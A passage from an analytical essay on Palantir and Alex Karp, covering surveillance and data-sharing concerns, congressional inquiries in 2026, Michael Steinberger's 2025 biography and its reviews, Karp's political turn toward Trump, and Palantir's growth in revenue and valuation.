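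The denial could be true and the worry still justified, because officials can search linked databases together without copying them into a single store. Where each record is kept makes little difference to a person whose tax, health and travel records appear together on an official's screen. It matters more which agencies have connected which databases, under what legal authority, and who can search them, but the public record does not show this. American Oversight (2026), a group that litigates for government records, sued the administration in April 2026 to find out how several agencies use Palantir's systems to share personal data.

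There has been much less support for the fear that Palantir would sell its clients' records or keep them for itself. British campaigners still ask whether the company could use NHS data to develop profitable products, but this remains hypothetical. Palantir's reputation may be a more immediate problem. Duncan McCann of the Good Law Project, a campaign group, expects more patients to opt out of sharing their data as the company's role grows, which would make the data less useful for research and planning.

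The worries about predictive policing are the hardest to settle. An outsider could not judge whether the New Orleans programme was accurate or biased without the city's records of who was on the list, what the police did about them and what happened afterwards.

### Congress asks for answers

Most of the pressure on Palantir in Washington comes from Democrats, but Sulkin notes that two Republican members of Congress, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, have also warned that the company's government contracts could lead to mass surveillance.

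In April 2026, Democratic Representatives Dan Goldman and Nydia Velázquez and Senator Ron Wyden led a letter to DHS and ICE about Palantir's tools. Biometric Update reports that the letter raised the possible use of the technology against citizens, journalists and protesters, and cited an ICE agent's court testimony about ELITE. Goldman's office later said that both agencies had refused his requests. On 4 November, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees DHS, complained of the department's "repeated refusal to cooperate" and gave it until 2 December to answer all outstanding requests. His letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), covers the department's conduct in general and does not mention Palantir.

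Later that month, more than two dozen House Democrats, led by Delia Ramirez, wrote to Palantir and 11 other companies that sell technology to DHS, as Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies* reported on 25 November. They asked how the department uses the products and said they feared it was also collecting data on people engaged in protest and other constitutionally protected activity. IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026) adds that they asked whether confidentiality agreements limit what the companies can disclose. In 2020, Palantir gave such agreements as a reason for its silence.

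A company can ignore a letter like this at little legal risk. That will change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and gain the power to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists surveillance, DHS and ICE among the subjects lawmakers have said they will pursue. A committee could then demand ELITE's audit trail, if ICE has kept one, and find out which users have searched for which people.

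## From the article to the 2025 book

Steinberger's biography of Karp, *The Philosopher in the Valley*, came out on 4 November 2025 from Avid Reader Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster. It grew directly out of the magazine article. In the prologue to the Spanish edition, *El filósofo de Silicon Valley*, Steinberger (2026) writes that the article ran to about 9,000 words and that he felt there was more to say.

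### How the article led to the book

Steinberger and Karp had been classmates at Haverford but had never spoken when the magazine assigned Steinberger the profile. They first met in April 2019 at Palantir's New York office, for an off-the-record conversation. Over the following months they met again in New York, Washington, Paris and Vermont. In September 2021, almost a year after the article appeared, Steinberger visited Karp in New Hampshire to propose a book. He had been reporting it for a few weeks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

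Albergotti (2025), in the Semafor news article *Is Alex Karp for real?*, says that Steinberger spent six years interviewing Karp. Those six years must have begun in 2019, so they include the interviews for the 2020 profile. This makes the book better evidence about Karp in 2019 than most biographies written later would be, because Steinberger interviewed him at the time and did not have to rely on his memories.

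### The terms of access

Karp told Steinberger that he cooperated because he expected someone to write a book about Palantir, and it made sense to help an author he knew and liked. He gave Albergotti another reason, that the job suited a wine writer, someone who could describe differences in "soil and light and year and a grape", especially before the company's finances were public.

The second reason fits the article better than the book, since Palantir had published its accounts a year before Steinberger proposed the book. It doesn't fit the article perfectly either, because the magazine chose the writer and Karp could only decide whether to talk to him. Karp may have thought of this reason later.

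Steinberger believes Karp's main reason, which Karp did not give, was that after the listing he wanted recognition as the chief architect of Palantir's success. Journalists habitually wrote of "Peter Thiel's Palantir", although Thiel had never run the company day to day. In *Karp's Quest to Save the Shire*, a review of the book for the Washington Free Beacon, Michael Rosen objected that Steinberger does not say how he knows this, and that Karp's name is already synonymous with the company. The first objection is fair, since Steinberger is inferring a motive, but the second is truer of 2025 than of 2021.

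Karp was generous with his time. He and Steinberger talked mostly in person, and often by phone or video, though Karp usually became distracted after 30 to 45 minutes. Steinberger also interviewed Karp's mother and his brother Ben, but their father was too ill. Karp has long-term relationships with two women and refused to put Steinberger in touch with them. Steinberger met one of them only by chance.

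Steinberger also turned down a standing offer to travel on Karp's private jet. He worried that accepting might compromise the book, and that Karp, whose patience he depended on, would tire of him.

Steinberger's access gave the book details that filings and procurement records would not contain. Axios credits the book with first reporting that Thiel, aware that he had become a public relations problem, offered to leave Palantir's board during Trump's first presidency. The book also reports that Karp publicly supported the Israeli government after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but was privately furious, mostly with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, about the security failures that preceded it.

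Access can also mislead. Karp's main home in New Hampshire had a sofa and a few chairs but otherwise looked unoccupied, and Steinberger took this partly as a sign of asceticism. In the radio interview *New book explores the world of Palantir's CEO*, Inskeep asked him how Karp lives. Steinberger replied that the book calls Karp's homes modest, but that Karp had just bought a $120 million property. "I guess I gave him too much credit in the book," he said, laughing. By Steinberger's count, Karp owned about 20 properties, so a bare living room in one of them was not strong evidence of modest tastes.

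A writer with unusual access to a person also risks explaining too much by that person's character. Steinberger argues that nobody can understand Palantir without understanding Karp, and that the company's personal mission was to make the world safer for Karp, who had felt vulnerable since childhood. This plausibly explains how Karp pitches the company and which countries he refuses to sell to, but it does much less to explain why an aircraft maker or a health service would buy the software.

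### Karp's support for Trump

The biggest difference between Karp in 2019 and Karp in the book is political. In 2019, when he named fascism as his biggest fear, he treated defending the West and defending liberal democracy as the same thing. After the book came out, Steinberger told Zeteo that Karp was "all in on the second Trump presidency". Karp has said much the same. In a recording Inskeep played, he said at a New York Times event that he cared about two issues, immigration and America's power to deter its enemies, and that "this president has performed" on both.

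In Steinberger's account, Karp's politics changed gradually at first. Even while he still called himself a progressive, Karp opposed affirmative action and firmly supported the right to own guns. During Joe Biden's presidency, he rarely spoke well of the Democrats and often praised Republicans, even Trump. Steinberger assumed for a while that Karp was being contrary, then concluded that he was moving to the right.

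The 7 October attack, which killed 1,200 people in Israel, and the campus protests against Israel that followed led Karp to break with the Democrats. There were protests at Haverford too, and Karp had long complained, half-jokingly, that the college never invited him to speak. In *New book offers glimpse inside world of controversial tech firm Palantir*, Steinberger told Rogin and Corkery that the grievance turned serious after the attack and that Karp vowed never to give the college money.

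Steinberger told Inskeep that Karp had previously thought of immigration as a political danger for the Democrats, because voters would turn to someone who listened if the party ignored their concerns. After the attack in Israel, Karp came to see immigration itself as bad for American Jews, and this led him to support Trump. Steinberger told Rogin and Corkery that Karp had disagreed with Trump's views on immigration during the first presidency. Karp now believes that voters showed in 2024 that they wanted to keep the country's demographics as they were, and that this gave Trump the authority for his crackdown.

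This explains Karp's break with the Democrats better than his support for Trump. Vincent points out that in August 2024, ten months after the attack, Karp was still saying he would not vote for Trump. The obvious event between that statement and his later enthusiasm is Trump's victory, which put Trump in charge of a government that buys Palantir's software.

Albergotti reports that critics accuse Karp of not believing what he says and of changing position to suit a business that depends on government money. Karp replied that he has many faults but is not "primarily money driven". Thiel told Steinberger that Karp is probably more motivated by money than he thinks.

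There is decent evidence that Karp was sincere about much of this. His support for Israel and for a strong military predates Trump's return to power. Albergotti notes that other technology executives have courted Trump more cautiously, while Karp's outspokenness has driven some employees away. Karp probably moved away from the Democrats out of conviction, and Palantir's interests made it easier for him to move toward Trump, but outsiders can't know how much each contributed.

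Karp denies that his core beliefs have changed, though he concedes that they differ in nuance. He told Albergotti that he is "probably a more hardened progressive" than before. He said that as a student he was more open to putting equity above equality, and that he would still be open to it if he saw it work anywhere. Rosen quotes him telling Steinberger that his whole family is progressive and "we were never in favor of open borders".

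Karp has a point about borders, because opposing open borders was never the same as supporting Trump. But that distinction also limits his defence. If Steinberger is right, Karp once disagreed with Trump's immigration policy and now supports it, so he has changed his mind on one of the two issues he says he cares about. In the book, Karp also repeats his older argument, complaining of "left-wing people fostering right-wing populist movements" by refusing to be adults about immigration and antisemitism. That may justify anger with the left, but it gives him little reason to support the movement he says the left has fostered.

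Karp's fear of fascism is harder to assess, because he and his critics disagree about whether Trump is a fascist. Steinberger notes in his prologue that many scholars called the language of Trump's 2024 campaign fascist, and that John Kelly and Mark Milley, former generals who served under Trump, called him a fascist. Karp told Albergotti that it was "pretty absurd" to see Trump's election as the end of democratic accountability, since either party could still win an election. The Democrats' victory in the 2026 congressional elections supports him on that point.

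But an election might not change Palantir's position. Steinberger told Zeteo that the company's technology had become so indispensable that a future administration could not get rid of it even if it wanted to. That may be too strong, but even a weaker version would mean that replacing Palantir is harder than voting out the officials who use its software.

### Profits and valuation

In his 2020 post, Arnold asked whether Palantir could ever bring in enough revenue to make a profit. He estimated that the world had only about 300 potential customers on the scale of the CIA, and dozens of start-ups were pursuing them. Palantir made its first profit in late 2022 and, according to Steinberger, was profitable in every later quarter the book covers. Vincent dates the first profit to 2023, probably meaning the first profitable full year. In September 2024 Palantir joined the S&P 500, an index of large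 US companies, which Karp considered its most important milestone up to then.

Growth has since accelerated. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 96% from a year earlier to $2.3 billion, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). Profit was $1.128 billion, according to *Palantir Technologies Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX. Palantir therefore took in about three times as much in that quarter as in all of 2019, and kept nearly half of it as profit.

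Dina (2026), in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, also reported that Palantir's revenue from US companies had exceeded its revenue from the US government. Arnold's doubts proved wrong mainly because he was counting intelligence agencies and similar buyers, while much of the growth came from businesses. The shift also weakens the claim that Palantir depends on government money, though the company still has a great deal to lose from a quarrel with the White House.

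Palantir's market value has risen faster than its business. The company was worth $415 billion in December 2025 (Lazarus, 2025, *Alex Karp credits his dyslexia for Palantir’s $415 billion success*), about 27 times the value implied by its 2020 reference price. Albergotti put 2025 revenue at roughly $4 billion, so investors were paying about $100 for every dollar of annual sales. That price makes sense only if Palantir keeps growing fast for many more years. When the company announced its 96% rise in revenue, the shares gained 1.5% and then fell amid a wider sell-off in technology stocks.

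Vincent thinks Steinberger missed part of the explanation. Vincent calls Palantir a "meme stock", a share that small investors promote to one another online with jokes and slogans until their faith in it helps hold up the price. Palantir's small investors share clips of Karp insulting financial analysts and call him "Daddy Karp". In Vincent's view, Karp's persona as a "batshit-crazy CEO", as he describes himself, helps support the share price, which seems like something a biography of him should consider. Palantir's later profits show that the company had more than jokes behind it, but not that its share price was reasonable.

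Palantir awarded Karp a pay package worth $1.1 billion in 2020, the largest for the head of any listed company that year. Albergotti, citing Bloomberg, reports that Karp has sold about $3 billion of stock since the listing, and puts his fortune at more than $18 billion.

### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was fair to Karp and whether it went deep enough. The two US trade reviews, which share the book's title, reached opposite verdicts. Kirkus Reviews' *The Philosopher in the Valley* gave the book a star and called it "engrossing" and a "chilling portrait of genius in the yoke of authoritarianism". It acknowledged that Palantir's software had helped develop drugs and deliver food to refugees, but contrasted Karp's remark about fascism with his support for Trump.

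Kirkus also wrote that Palantir's privacy controls "fell by the wayside in time", citing as evidence a list of federal agencies that became clients. This claim is probably wrong, and it is harsher than Steinberger's own view that clients decide how strictly to apply the controls.

Publishers Weekly called *The Philosopher in the Valley* "scattershot" and found its discussion of the technology vague. It singled out Steinberger's claim that Palantir was arguably the most interesting company in the world and possibly one of the most dangerous, calling it "overhyped and ill-supported". The complaint about vagueness matters because readers need to understand what the software can do and who controls it to judge whether the company is dangerous.

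In the New Statesman, Vincent considered the book well researched but found its accounts of Palantir's work during the pandemic and the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan unavoidably dry, because the software's contribution was mundane. His more serious criticism was that Steinberger did not examine closely enough how Karp, his company and his politics had changed. In the epilogue, Steinberger meets Karp over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, after protests and resignations over Palantir's contracts with the Israeli military. Vincent found their conversation, most of which Steinberger paraphrases, "far from satisfying". Karp blamed progressives for the administration's policies and added that "being unpopular pays the bills". Vincent acknowledged that the book's timing was partly to blame, since Trump had been back in office for less than six months.

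Rosen had the opposite complaint. He wondered how someone as brilliant as Karp could have given such access to a reporter "intent on smearing him". He objected to the description of Palantir's reach as "tentacular", to the attention given to failed early deals, and to what he saw as an exaggerated account of one employee's work with Cambridge Analytica. Above all, he thought Steinberger treated Karp's support for Israel, which Rosen considered a virtue, as a sin.

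Rosen's own review makes the charge of a smear hard to believe. He cites the book's portrait of Karp as a respectful boss who encouraged his staff to speak their minds. He also quotes from it a Marine commander who believed that bringing Palantir to Afghanistan saved more lives than leading Marines in the field had, and an Airbus chief executive who called hiring the company one of the best decisions of his career. A writer who wanted to smear Karp would have left most of this out. Rosen shows convincingly that Steinberger disapproves of some things Rosen admires, but that is a political difference.

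Benjamin Van Horrick's review in another conservative magazine, The American Spectator, *Flying Too Close to the Sun?*, raised no such objection. Van Horrick, a Marine Corps major, wrote that Steinberger's interviews with Karp gave the book "much-needed nuance and depth". He worried instead about lock-in, arguing that once an organisation has arranged its data around Palantir's model of people, things and events, changing suppliers becomes prohibitively complex. This supports Steinberger's remark to Zeteo about indispensability and gives a technical reason for it, unrelated to Karp's personality.

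### Arnold's omissions, five years later

Arnold complained in 2020 that Steinberger relied too heavily on Karp, and in 2025 Rosen accused him of trying to smear Karp. Both could be right, because Arnold was criticising Steinberger's sources and Rosen was criticising his judgements.

The book draws on sources other than Karp, but the ones that reviewers mention are mostly relatives, colleagues and satisfied customers, who probably know a lot about him and wish him well. Vincent's objection to the epilogue resembles Arnold's earlier one, because on the most contested question Steinberger mainly reports what Karp said.

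The book does fill the first gap on Arnold's list, the dispute over military procurement. Its sixth chapter is about Palantir's fight with the Army, and Van Horrick mentions the lawsuit that the company won. The book also covers the Cambridge Analytica affair.

Rosen may be referring to the i2 case when he complains about the space given to "meritless lawsuits that settled for nuisance value", but he does not name it. If he did mean i2, "nuisance value" would be a guess, because the terms of the settlement were sealed. None of the five reviews mentions HBGary, the most important omission from the 2020 article.
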